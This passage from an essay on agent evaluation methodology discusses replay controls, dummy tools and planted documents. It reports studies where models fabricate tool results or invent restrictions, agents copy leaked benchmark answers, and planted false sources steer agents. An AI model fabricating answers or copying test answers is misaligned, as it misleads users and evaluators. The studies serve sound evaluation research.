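It is fairly clear what giving a baseline the same data would mean for patient records and web pages, but less clear when a system processes its data heavily before the model sees them. *GazeMind* (2026) describes a system for smart glasses that uses eye movements to estimate whether the wearer's mental effort is low, moderate or high. GPT-4o receives a table of the last five seconds of eye movements, rules for interpreting them in the current task, a profile of the user, and three similar, correctly labeled samples from other people. The system was right 62.73% of the time on 46 people who were not in its database.

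In the main comparison, the baselines got the eye movements but not the added context. GPT-4o scored 39.62%, and a Transformer (here a neural network trained only for this task) scored 37.16%. The system's leads of 23 and 26 points therefore reflect both the context and everything else in the system. In an appendix, the researchers also gave both baselines the context.

| System | Eye movements only | With added context |
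|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | 37.16% | 45.38% |
| **GPT-4o, ordinary prompting** | 39.62% | 44.19% |
| **GazeMind** | Not applicable | 62.73% |

The Transformer gained 8 points when it was given the context as numbers, so the context was useful, but the model still scored 17 points below GazeMind. This makes it unlikely that any competent model would have matched GazeMind with the same information. However, this result alone doesn't rule out that GPT-4o is simply better at the task and would have reached 63% however the researchers presented the data.

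The second check tests that possibility by keeping GPT-4o and changing how its context is prepared. The researchers replaced the written rules with rules from a decision tree, the user profile with raw measurements, and their method of finding similar samples with a standard one. GPT-4o gained less than 5 points. This check alone wouldn't show whether a cheaper conventional model could do just as well with GazeMind's version of the context, which is what the first check tests.

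GPT-4o had access to the same database as GazeMind but didn't necessarily read the same data, because a different method of finding similar samples will often pick different ones. The researchers therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the advantage comes from how the system structures the context and not from access to it. The samples matter a great deal, since adding them raised GazeMind's own score from 49.10% to 62.73%. The researchers could have separated the effect of better samples from that of better presentation by putting GazeMind's three samples into the ordinary prompt.

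None of the 23 points is due to autonomy, even though the researchers call GazeMind an agent. Fixed code assembles the context, and GPT-4o answers a single query. The model can't retrieve another sample or a longer stretch of eye movements. By the definition used here, all the systems in the table belong in the row without autonomy, and they differ only in their data, their model and how the data reach the model.

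### How much to hand over

The evaluator has to decide what "all the relevant data" includes, and both a narrow and a broad choice cause problems.

Giving a model only the right documents removes the work of selecting them. In BrowseComp-Plus, o3 already had the answer when it looked for supporting pages, and people then checked the results. The 93.5% score is a good measure of how well gpt-4.1 reads and confirms that the documents contain the answers, but no one could deploy a system that works this way. An evaluator could restore some of the selection work by adding each question's distracting documents, so that the model would have to tell good evidence from bad but not search for it. At the average length, the 82 documents would total about 427,000 words, which only models with very large context windows could take in.

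Models can do worse when they are given all the relevant data. Hager and colleagues found that their models usually did best with the history and one kind of test. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 points higher with only the scan reports than with the full information, and its accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher with only the laboratory results. Rearranging the same information changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. An agent that ordered only the best test could therefore have beaten the full-information score, but the best test depended on the disease, which the model was supposed to work out.

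Some of this overload may have been due to the input limits of models at the time. An average case took up 2,080 tokens and the longest 15,023, more than three times what the models could accept, so they received some cases only as summaries. Current models can read far longer prompts, but they may not use all of a long record well. An evaluator can check by giving the baseline the same record in two orders, or with and without the normal laboratory results. Hager and colleagues found that leaving out the normal results generally helped.

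An evaluator can't give a baseline all of a large corpus. The BrowseComp-Plus documents contain about 519 million words, and *CORE* (2026) also tests agents on a version of the benchmark that uses a general web collection of 553 million documents. The evaluator therefore has to choose what the baseline reads, which is itself a search. The selection may leave out relevant documents, and the agent can then find evidence that the "full-information" baseline never had.

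In medicine, much of the information doesn't exist until someone orders a test, and a hospital can't run every test on every patient. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a baseline that receives all the available information about Hager's patients without having to choose tests, and calls this an unrealistic way to diagnose.

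A less obvious problem with old records is that they contain the tests that the patient's own doctors thought worth doing. If a doctor suspected a gallbladder problem and ordered an ultrasound, the baseline gets both the report and a hint about what the doctor suspected. The model therefore benefits from the doctor's autonomy despite having none of its own, and part of the gathering gap may reflect how well the doctors chose tests. To find out what a model could do with the agent's own choices, evaluators have to give it the evidence that the agent collected.

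## Replaying the agent's evidence to a model that did not gather it

Psychologists used this kind of test long before language models existed. In a yoked control, a passive subject receives exactly the input that an active subject produced, so the two differ only in who was in control. In a classic 1963 experiment, Held and Hein used pairs of kittens in which one walked about and an apparatus moved the other along with it. Both kittens had the same views, but only one chose where to go. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) report in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that only the active kitten developed adequate vision, and they built a similar experiment for software.

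The "tandem" experiment paired two programs that learn Atari games by trial and error. The active program learned from games it played itself, while the passive one learned from those same games, in the same order, without playing during training. Across 57 games, the passive program generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active program. In a second version, the researchers froze a trained program and kept training an exact copy on the games the frozen program played. The copy rapidly got worse at all but the easiest games.

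Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to moves that the active player rarely made. The data contained few examples of these moves, so the passive program could overrate one and had no chance to correct the error by trying it. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive program's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

A language model's parameters stay fixed during a test, so neither the agent nor a model that reads the agent's evidence learns anything lasting. The tandem result therefore doesn't imply that the reader will fail. But the design still works as a replay control, which gives a model without autonomy the evidence that an agent gathered.

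For the second hospital, this would divide the 7 points that the agent added to the fixed extract. Suppose the hospital logs every record the agent read, pastes those records into the chatbot's prompt, and gets 70 right answers (another invented number):

Agent − Extract = (Replay − Extract) + (Agent − Replay)

7 = 5 + 2

The chatbot gains 5 points from the agent's choice of records, and the other 2 points come from everything else about running as an agent. Both are part of the effect of autonomy. If the replay had scored 72, the agent's whole advantage would have come from choosing records, but the hospital would still need the agent to choose them.

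### AgentIdeaBench

Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a replay in *AGENTIDEABENCH* to study how models come up with research ideas. Each model received the name of a narrow subfield of computer science, physics, biology, chemistry or medicine and wrote a paragraph of 80 to 150 words proposing a new, testable hypothesis. The researchers compared four conditions, using 28 mostly open-weight models, 10 subfields and three hypotheses per model and subfield.

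| Condition | What the model could read | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall-only** | Nothing beyond the names of the discipline and subfield | 4.82 |
| **Static** | Titles and abstracts of papers that the researchers chose | 4.72 |
| **Replay** | Titles and abstracts of up to ten papers that the same model had found as an agent | 4.80 |
| **Active** | Whatever the model found in up to ten calls to a search tool for scientific papers | 5.06 |

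Three language models acted as critics and scored each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on originality, impact, feasibility, clarity and specificity. For each quality, the researchers dropped the highest of the three scores and averaged the other two. They then combined the five averages, giving originality the most weight. A program also searched for earlier papers similar to each hypothesis, and the critics had to judge originality against those papers.

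The same arithmetic divides the agent's lead:

Active − Static = (Replay − Static) + (Active − Replay)

The first term on the right is 0.08 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.19), which is not significant. The second is 0.26 (0.15 to 0.37). They add up to the total of 0.33, apart from rounding. Mo and colleagues call the terms content and process, and conclude that the advantage comes from deciding what to read over several turns, not from the particular papers.

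The recall-only result seems to support them. Models with the researchers' papers scored 0.09 lower than recall-only models, which had no papers, but the difference is within the noise. The replay score is almost the same as the recall-only score, so neither set of papers made a measurable difference when given in a single prompt. Active beat recall-only by 0.23 (0.12 to 0.34).

### The papers that the replay left out

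The conclusion about process holds only if the replay contained what the agent read, but the replay often contained only a small part of that. Each search returned up to ten papers with their abstracts, and another command listed up to 15 of a paper's references. The agents averaged 7.6 calls. The replay kept only the first ten papers from the searches and none of the reference lists.

A single search can fill all ten places. The replay then shows only the results of the agent's first query, which the agent wrote before reading anything, and omits the papers it looked for in response to what it read. The replay is then similar to a fixed search with one query written by the model. The 0.26 is therefore closer to the agent step measured in the three-way comparisons than to the effect of process with the evidence held constant, and some of it may come from data access.

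Later searches can matter a great deal. In one case from *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering*, the agent's third search returned an uninformative passage from the right document. The agent then put the date back into its query, and its fourth search found the passage it needed. A replay limited to the first few results would probably have missed that passage.

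The missing papers may not explain the 0.26, however. Mo and colleagues also varied the number of calls for five models. Allowing five calls instead of one raised two models' scores by 0.72 and 0.81, but changed the other three by at most 0.25. One of those three, Qwen3.5 397B, had scored 0.89 higher in Active than in Static in the main test. Much of that gain probably came from something other than its later searches, but the comparison is rough because scores in the two tests were at different levels.

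Because the model's parameters are fixed, everything an agent has gained by searching when it writes its hypothesis is in its context window, which holds the instructions, its own commands and the results. The researchers had switched off the models' thinking mode, so there was no hidden reasoning. Apart from the missing papers, the process term therefore has few possible sources. It could come from the text of the agent's own queries or from differences in instructions and layout. A small part could also come from failed runs, because the researchers didn't score an agent that produced no usable hypothesis.

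### Turns, computation and judges

Mo and colleagues acknowledge that Active combines control over retrieval with several turns and tool use, and that they didn't separate these. An agent also uses more computation. In one group of tests, an Active run took about seven model calls, whereas the replay takes one. With thinking switched off, the model in the replay must write its hypothesis immediately.

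More computation can raise these scores considerably. With four models, the researchers ran the agent three times and kept the hypothesis that the critics scored highest, which increased the average from 5.31 to 6.10. A real user couldn't select hypotheses by the critics' scores, so this gain of 0.79 is an upper limit on the benefit of extra runs. But the gain is three times the process term, and the replay condition got no extra attempts.

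All the scores also depend on model critics. In a preliminary check on 100 pairs of computer science hypotheses, the critics agreed with the majority of human annotators on 77%, and on 96% of the 27 pairs with a large difference in score. Averaging over many hypotheses removes the critics' random errors, but not any consistent preference for the way agents write.

Such a preference is possible here because feasibility accounts for about two thirds of the gain under the weights used. Across all 40 subfields in the main comparison, Active raised feasibility by 1.21 points and clarity by 0.63, while originality changed by −0.14, which is within the noise. A critic may rate a hypothesis as more feasible when it names methods and datasets from papers the agent has just read, whether or not the experiment would work. The researchers consider a study in which experts rate the ideas' novelty to be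 the most important check they haven't run.

### Gains that vary by model

The average gain also hides large differences between models. These scores are from the main comparison of 40 subfields.

| Model | Static | Active | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.1** | 5.13 | 6.33 | +1.21 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 5.78 | 6.79 | +1.00 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 6.89 | 7.14 | +0.25 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 6.70 | 6.68 | −0.01 |
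| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6.90 | 6.88 | −0.02 |
| **Gemma-2 27B** | 4.02 | 3.20 | −0.82 |

Of the 28 models in the main group, 19 gained. The weakest quarter lost 0.18 points on average, and the strongest quarter gained 0.76. Mo and colleagues suggest that a weak model uses what it finds to restate existing work, which lowers its originality score. The correlation between a model's Static score and its gain was 0.69 for these 28 models, but it fell to 0.18 and was no longer significant when the researchers added 35 closed models, including several frontier models. The trend among the original 28 may therefore not extend to very large gains for the best models.

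The researchers can't tell whether the frontier models already know the literature well enough or the critics can't recognise further improvement. They ran the replay only on the 28 models, so the −0.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that neither its evidence nor its process mattered, or that one helped and the other did harm.

In other comparisons of active and passive models, the gain also depends on the model. *RevengeBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out the program behind a game player's behaviour. Letting them run their own experiments helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but mostly with the stronger models. The passive models saw different observations from the active ones, so the comparison wasn't a replay.

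In *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models learning the layout of simulated rooms scored lower when they explored by themselves than when they received a ready-made record of an exploration. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% with the record and 46.0% exploring by itself, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5% and 57.3%. But a scripted explorer had produced the record, and such explorers covered the rooms in about 9 steps, while the models needed at least 14. The 11-point loss for GPT-5.2 therefore combines the effect of poorer exploration with any loss from exploring and reasoning in the same run. Giving GPT-5.2 a record of its own exploration would separate the two effects.

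### Studies that separate gathering from reading

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) tested whether agents lose more by collecting poor evidence or by reading it badly. Their agents ran a simulated greenhouse for a year, tried different settings for temperature, light and ventilation, and then recommended one combination. Three low-cost language models finished 3.99 to 5.60 euros per square metre below a numerical optimiser, which had the advantage of starting from a standard grower's settings.

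The researchers then took the final evidence from 64 of these years, 16 from each of the four methods. They gave each set to all three language models, which answered in a single step, and to the optimiser's recommendation procedure. Compared with the recommendations of the methods that had gathered the evidence, the language models' were on average 0.40 to 0.64 euros worse and the optimiser's were 0.85 euros better. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, and all were much smaller than the original gap. Interpreting the evidence better would therefore have recovered little of the loss, which more likely came from where the models started and what they tried.

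In this test, a model that hadn't run the greenhouse did about as well with the evidence as the method that had. That differs from the AgentIdeaBench result, perhaps because these packets contained all the evidence available before the final recommendation. In the original analysis, though, all three language models did significantly worse when rereading the evidence. Ding and Feng then found that the optimiser and a prediction tool had received data fields in the wrong order. After they corrected this and reran the affected parts, the losses were no longer significant.

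Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, built a system that separates gathering evidence from judging it. They compared a single search with several adaptive search procedures and with an agent that chose its own tools. In each case, a separate call to the same small model judged the claim from a packet of at most eight passages. The judge never saw the agent's notes, so the agent could improve the verdict only by selecting better passages.

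The agent showed no clear gain over a single search. When the collections were small, the single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so the agent had almost nothing left to find. With the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, the single search's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The agent changed what the judge read but didn't recover the lost accuracy, and it showed no clear gain on 714 further claims either. The agent's model had 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might search better.

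### A stricter replay

A replay that avoids these problems is mostly a matter of careful logging. An evaluator could run it as follows.

1. **Log what the agent saw.** The log should contain the text that entered the agent's context window, which can be less than the search engine returned. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, each search returns 50 paragraphs, but only the first ten reach the agent.
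2. **Replay all of it in the same order.** The same model receives the full text as the agent saw it, including reference lists, error messages and any point where the harness cut a document short. It has no tools.
3. **Match the token budget.** The evidence should take up as many tokens as it did for the agent, and the reader should be allowed to write as much before answering as the agent wrote between searches.
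4. **Keep the later steps the same.** Pavlíček and colleagues describe a judge that correctly reasoned that a passage refuted a claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check then changed the answer to "not enough information". If only one of the two systems has such a check, the replay measures the effect of the check as well.
5. **Repeat each run.** The same researchers found that identical requests could produce different verdicts.

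Two further arms would show where any remaining difference comes from. In one, the reader also gets the agent's queries and notes. A reader given the complete transcript, including any hidden reasoning, is in the same position as the agent just before its final answer, so their scores should match apart from random variation, and a larger difference would mean something is wrong with the setup. Ding and Feng ran a similar check, and the optimiser's procedure reproduced its own recommendation for all 16 of its packets.

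In the other replay, the reader receives the results one batch at a time and writes a note after each, but a program supplies whatever the agent saw next. This is the closest equivalent to the passive kitten. The reader has as many turns as the agent but doesn't choose what it sees, so comparing this replay with the single-prompt one shows what the turns contribute.

An evaluator comparing two agents can also exchange their evidence. Each model answers the same questions twice, once from the evidence it gathered and once from the other's. (The numbers are invented.)

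| | Evidence gathered by A | Evidence gathered by B |
|---|---|---|
| **A answers** | 72 | 62 |
| **B answers** | 69 | 59 |

Suppose agent A leads agent B by 13 points when each reads its own evidence. Replacing A's evidence with B's lowers the score by 10 points whichever model reads it, and replacing A's model with B's lowers it by 3 whichever evidence it reads, so B's developers should work on its searches. In real results, the effect of the evidence may depend on which model reads it, because an agent searches for what it doesn't know, and a model with different gaps in its knowledge may need other documents. The comparison also requires both agents to have worked on the same questions. Ding and Feng took each method's packets from different greenhouse sites, so they couldn't compare the quality of the evidence across methods.

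## Experiments that alter the agent's tools or data

Researchers can exchange evidence between systems without changing the agents, but they can also alter an agent's tools or data and measure how its score changes. Some turn its tools on and off while keeping the task the same. Others keep the agent the same and change the data its tools return, for instance by planting a false document in the corpus. The altered setup then serves as the baseline for the original one.

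### From plain reasoning to a working calculator

A model that gets a calculator also gets new instructions, a format for calling the tool and a loop to run in, and any of these could change its score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated these effects by moving from a model that only reasons in writing to an agent with working tools, one change at a time. One test used 500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, each in its original form and in four versions with extra sentences that don't help to solve it. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

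| Condition | What the model has | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain reasoning** | Instructions to work step by step, no tools | 90.72% |
| **Tool-style prompt** | A prompt in the format for tool calls, still no tools | 86.76% |
| **Dummy tool** | A calculator that returns nothing useful | 48.84% |
| **Working tool** | A calculator that works | 76.60% |

The differences between neighbouring rows add up to the difference between the first row and the last:

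Working − Plain = (Working − Dummy) + (Dummy − Style) + (Style − Plain)

−14.12 = 27.76 − 37.92 − 3.96

The working calculator adds 27.76 points for a model that is already running as an agent, but the switch to tool calling removes 37.92 points and the new format another 3.96. The researchers call these losses the tool-use tax. Data access does not explain these changes, because the model receives the same problem in all four conditions and the calculator adds no data.

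The dummy condition probably exaggerates the loss from tool calling, because the agent's prompt instructed the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. A model that followed this instruction could hardly solve the problem when the calculator returned nothing. The dummy condition would exaggerate the gain from a working calculator by the same amount, since both figures are differences from its score of 48.84%. Their sum, a loss of 10.16 points, doesn't depend on the dummy condition because it is the working agent's score minus the score with the tool-style prompt.

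Part of the loss remained in another condition, where the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model typed in. GPT-4.1-mini still got only 82.24% right, 8.48 points below its score with plain reasoning. The extra sentences don't explain the loss either, although the paper presents the tax mainly as a problem with distracting text. On the original problems alone, the agent trailed plain reasoning by 17.8 points, more than the average of 14.12 over all five versions. The gap was also larger on the original problems for the other two models.

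On HotpotQA, the multi-passage test from the ReAct study, the agent lost only 0.62 points with GPT-4.1-mini, 1.12 with Qwen3-32B and 2.47 with Qwen3-4B. Its tools mainly searched and read passages that were available in every condition. For GPT-4.1-mini, tool calling with dummy tools lowered the score by 0.78 points, and working tools raised it by only 1.57, presumably because the model could often answer without them. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a clumsy step does less harm in answering a factual question than in a long calculation, where one error makes the result wrong.

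The models tested were small or older, and their losses on GSM8K ranged from 14.12 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 33.36 for Qwen3-4B. The researchers also changed the harness by training a small program to decide, whenever the agent was about to answer, whether to make it keep working. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12% on problems not used in training. The size of the loss therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a current frontier model might lose very little.

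### What a dummy tool should return

Dummy tools are useful beyond arithmetic because they let an evaluator directly measure autonomy without data access. The agent keeps its prompts, tools and loop, but nothing it does can bring in new information. The memorization harness in the fruit-fly study came close to this. With a dummy search tool, an evaluator could fill the Y(1,0) cell for almost any search agent, although the result depends on what the tool returns.

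Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for a fictional value, such as a bank balance, and always returned an unusable reply. When the tool reported an error, the model never misled the user. When the tool reported success but the value read "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of responses either presented an unsupported value as the answer or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. When the result was empty, 8.1% did. A dummy tool that reports success therefore partly measures how the model responds to a misleading reply, so an explicit error message is the cleaner choice.

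An error message may lead the model to report the failure and stop when it could have answered from memory. Reporting the failure was the right response in the test by Sethi and colleagues, since no model could have known the values. For ordinary questions, the evaluator should tell the model to answer as well as it can if its tools fail, and should put the same sentence in the prompt of every condition.

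Removing the tool avoids both problems, but simply having a tool available can change how a model behaves. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got 98.2% right without tools, but 63.5% when given a tool that was from the same field as the question but didn't help answer it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The scores of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B hardly changed.

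If an evaluator compares such an agent with the same model without tools, the difference reflects both the benefit of the data and the harm from having a tool available. Adding a third condition with a dummy tool separates the two effects. The harm may also be easy to fix. When Paturi and colleagues added one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions, Flash-Lite's score with the tool available rose from 23.4% to 64.4%.

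Evaluators can sometimes switch off an existing agent's search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, did this with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, and also tested the model its developers had started from. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions, the original model got 21.80% right, the agent without search 28.45% and the agent with search 40.61%. The 12.16-point gain from adding search can be read as the effect of data access. The 6.65-point gain of the agent without search over the original model may include no effect of autonomy, because the developers had also trained the agent's model further, and the researchers attribute the gain to that training.

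### Every combination of three tools

Rather than add tools one at a time, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, tested all eight combinations of three. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics, and Mathlib is its large shared library of definitions and theorems. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, had to translate 400 theorems from textbooks and lecture notes into Lean, without proving them. Its three tools were:

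- **Translation**, a draft from a smaller model trained for this task.
- **Compiler feedback**, the error messages Lean produces when it processes the code.
- **Search**, which looked up names in Mathlib and could also search the web.

A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models both judged that it meant the same as the original. The table gives the percentage of faithful translations. The core instructions stayed the same, and only the list of available tools changed.

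| Other tools | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| **Translation** | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| **Search** | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| **Translation and search** | 36.00 | 60.50 |

Compiler feedback had a main effect of 32.3 points (95% interval 28.7 to 35.9), search 6.8 points (3.6 to 10.0) and translation 0.9 points (−2.1 to 4.0). The effects of search and translation depended heavily on whether compiler feedback was available. Search added 12.4 points without compiler feedback and 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1. Translation added 3.9 points without feedback and subtracted 2.0 with it, an interaction of −5.9.

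Adding search to compiler feedback barely changed the score. The researchers' explanation is that search and the compiler draw on the same copy of Lean and Mathlib, so error messages supply much of what a search would have found. The agent's logs support this. Without the translation tool, adding search cut the number of compilations from 1,496 to 1,050, so it did save work.

Compiler feedback also showed the agent whether a translation met one of the two parts of the scoring rule, because a translation that didn't compile automatically failed. With no tools, 26.25% of the translations compiled, compared with 91.50% with feedback alone. Among those that compiled, the share judged faithful was about 75% without tools and 67% with feedback. The theorems that compiled without tools were probably easier, so feedback may not have made the translations less faithful. Still, the benefit of feedback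 came almost entirely from getting more translations to compile.

The 19.75% in the first cell is the model's score for a single answer, which the researchers used in place of an agent's score because they considered a loop with no tools equivalent to ordinary generation. But a model in a loop could still draft, check and revise its translation. If that had raised its score by 4 points, each main effect would be 1 point smaller, which would eliminate the effect of translation, and the interaction between search and feedback would shrink from −11.1 to −9.1. Compiler feedback would still have by far the largest effect.

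The substitution affects what the study can show about autonomy. The 13.25-point difference between a single answer and the agent with search combines the value of search and the loop. To separate them, the researchers could have run the loop without tools, or had a program look up the relevant Mathlib names and put them in the prompt for a single answer.

### A correct source and a false one

The studies above changed which tools an agent had, but an evaluator can also keep the tools the same and change a single fact in the data. Luo and Peng (2026) did this in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* with a test called AcquaBench. They let agents search for evidence on 135 HotpotQA questions for up to eight steps. In the first condition, agents could find only the normal documents. In the second, the researchers added a document with a sentence stating the correct answer. In the third, they replaced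 the answer in that sentence with a false one of the same type and roughly the same length.

One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. The agent got this wrong with the normal documents. It answered correctly when the planted sentence named Alain Robbe-Grillet, and when the sentence named someone else, it gave that name.

| Model | No added source | Correct source | False source | Correct minus false |
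|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The correct source raised scores by 11.3 to 18.0 points compared with no added source. But an extra document could affect an agent in other ways, such as by making it stop searching earlier. The false source controls for this because it has the same form, so the differences in the last column come from whether the planted answer is right. Luo and Peng point out that these differences combine the help from a true answer with the harm from a false one. For Llama, the true answer appears to have added 18 points and the false one to have removed 8, but this assumes that a document with neither answer would have changed nothing. A fourth condition, with an uninformative sentence in the same document,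 would test that assumption.

The effect persisted when no single document contained the whole answer. For 36 questions, one planted document linked the question to a code, and another gave the code's meaning. Llama then scored 11.8 points higher with correct sources than with false ones (95% interval 2.8 to 21.5), and Qwen2.5-32B scored 14.6 points higher (5.6 to 25.0). The researchers also tried to detect the planted answers by searching the agents' logs for one document that covered both the question and the agent's answer. This worked well when one document was enough but failed when the agent had to combine two. Searching logs for leaked answers can therefore miss an agent's dependence on the data, even when changing the data reveals it.

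The added data also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B led Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points (0.2 to 10.2) with the normal documents, but had no detectable lead once the correct source was added (a difference of −0.6 points, −5.2 to 4.1). Similarly, a test whose corpus states the answers outright could hide a real difference between an agent and its baseline.

AcquaBench measures how much an agent's score depends on particular data. It doesn't measure the effect of autonomy, because the agent controls its own steps in every condition. An evaluator could measure that effect by also giving the same three versions of the corpus to a fixed retrieval system. If a false source lowered the agent's score less than the fixed system's, the agent's freedom to keep searching might be helping it reject bad evidence. The models in this study are small and old, and the questions mostly have short answers,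 so current agents may respond quite differently to a planted sentence.

### Test answers on the web

Agents that search the live web can find test answers that no experimenter planted, because copies of many tests are already online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in the logs of three research agents from the company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face for about 3.4% of questions. In one log, an agent compared its answer with the one in the dataset and switched to the dataset's answer.

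The agents were generally more accurate on the affected questions, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This comparison keeps the questions and the agent fixed and changes only which pages the agent can reach. It is imperfect because blocking a site also removes its legitimate pages and, as Luo and Peng note, can change the rest of the search. When Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell too. This suggests that other sites also carry leaked material, although the date filter misses undated pages.

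If the 15% means percentage points, the leak raised the overall score by only about half a point because it affected so few questions. That could still change the ranking of two closely matched agents. Search as a whole had a much larger effect, roughly tripling one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

Leaked answers can be much more common on older tests. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Wang and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the answer to almost a quarter of the questions. Search raised its score from 72.47% to 87.34%, and some of that gain may have come from copying. Copied answers widen the agent's lead over a closed-book baseline, which can't look them up.

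However, a link to a test in the search results is weak evidence of a gain in accuracy. The agent was more accurate on questions with such a link on four of the six medical tests and less accurate on the other two. Retrieving the answer itself had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, the agent's provisional answer was right 7.69% of the time at the step when it retrieved the correct answer and 89.74% of the time one step later. Counting steps with no provisional answer as wrong somewhat exaggerates this jump.

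Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's 24.83% on all 149 questions and its 20.78% on those without a suspicious link. But their detector found the actual answer for only three questions, and those three could have raised the score by at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may reflect how hard the questions were.

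### An agent without its history

An agent's record of its own earlier results is also data. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a system that improves machine-learning programs over several rounds of experiments. After each round, a language model reads the best solution so far and a log of everything the system has tried. It then decides whether to refine that solution, extend it, start again from the original program or stop. The researchers hid some or all of this record from the model but kept the budget at ten rounds.

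| What the model sees | Forecasting error (lower is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **No history** | 0.4299 | 83.71% |
| **The last round only** | 0.4244 | 84.01% |
| **The full history** | 0.4172 | 84.63% |

The baseline programs had a forecasting error of 0.4382 and an image classification accuracy of 81.20%. Removing the history therefore eliminated about 60% of the improvement in forecasting but only about a quarter of the improvement in image classification. Both versions had the same budget, so the full system's advantage did not come from being allowed more experiments. On the forecasting task, the full system stopped after eight rounds, while the version without history found its best result in the fourth round and did not improve on it in the next six.

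The "no history" test changes autonomy as well as data. Without a record of the best solution, the model couldn't refine or extend it, so every round had to start from the original program. The system lost its saved code and two of its four options along with the information in the log. It still had some history, because the component that proposes new ideas read the full log in every condition. A cleaner test would hide only the log and keep the best program and all four options available.

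Luck may also have affected the results. The table lists the best result in each condition, apparently from a single run. The first improvement over the original forecasting program came earlier in both restricted conditions than with the full history.

### Why removal can overstate a component's value

Removing a component shows how much the existing agent relies on it. This can far exceed the benefit of having the component, because developers write the prompts, choose the other tools and sometimes train the model on the assumption that the component will be there. For example, GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 versions of the maths problems with the working calculator that it failed with the dummy one, but plain reasoning solved 744 of those 780. The model had been told not to do arithmetic in its head, an instruction that a developer without a calculator would never have given.

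Removing components one at a time can also double-count their contributions when they depend on each other. Suppose an agent needs one tool to find documents and another to open them, and it scores 80 with both tools but 40 if either or both are missing. Removing either tool lowers the score by 40 points, so the separate effects sum to 80, although the two tools together add only 40.

Removing a component understates its value when other components can replace it. Taking search away from the full Lean agent lowered its score by 1.75 points, while giving search to the model with no other tools raised that model's score by 13.25 points. The effects of removing each of the three Lean tools in turn add up to 24.75 points, but the full agent scored 40.75 points higher than the single-answer baseline.

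A fairer test lets developers use questions outside the final test to adapt the agent after they remove a tool or data source. Suppose the second hospital removed its agent's access to patient records without changing the prompts, and the score fell from 72 to 20. The records would appear to add 52 points. But the version the hospital set up to work without records scored 42, so the records would add only 30 points over an agent adapted to work without them.

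## Planning and reporting a comparison that separates the two effects

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that answers staff questions from its sales database, such as which northern customers have cut their orders by more than a fifth since spring. The agent writes an SQL query, reads the result, queries again if needed, and answers. A manager who wants to keep paying for the agent says that it "reasons autonomously over our data". Before testing that statement, the wholesaler has to turn it into a claim that a result could contradict.

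### The claim and the cells

A testable version would be that, on questions from our sales staff, a model that chooses its own queries gives more correct answers than the same model in a fixed procedure with the same database. This specifies the questions, the factor that varies, what stays the same and how to measure success. It also determines that the cells to run are Y(0,1) and Y(1,1).

For Y(0,1), the model can write one query from the question and a description of the tables. A program runs the query and returns the result, and the model answers. This is still fixed retrieval, because the model can't run another query after seeing the result.

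The two cells without data would add little here. No model learned the wholesaler's orders in training, so both scores should be near zero. If both are exactly zero, the interaction equals the autonomy effect with data and gives no new information. A short closed-book run is still worth the money because it identifies questions that a model can guess from their wording.

Other claims need other designs. All of those below should use the same model, questions and scorer on both sides.

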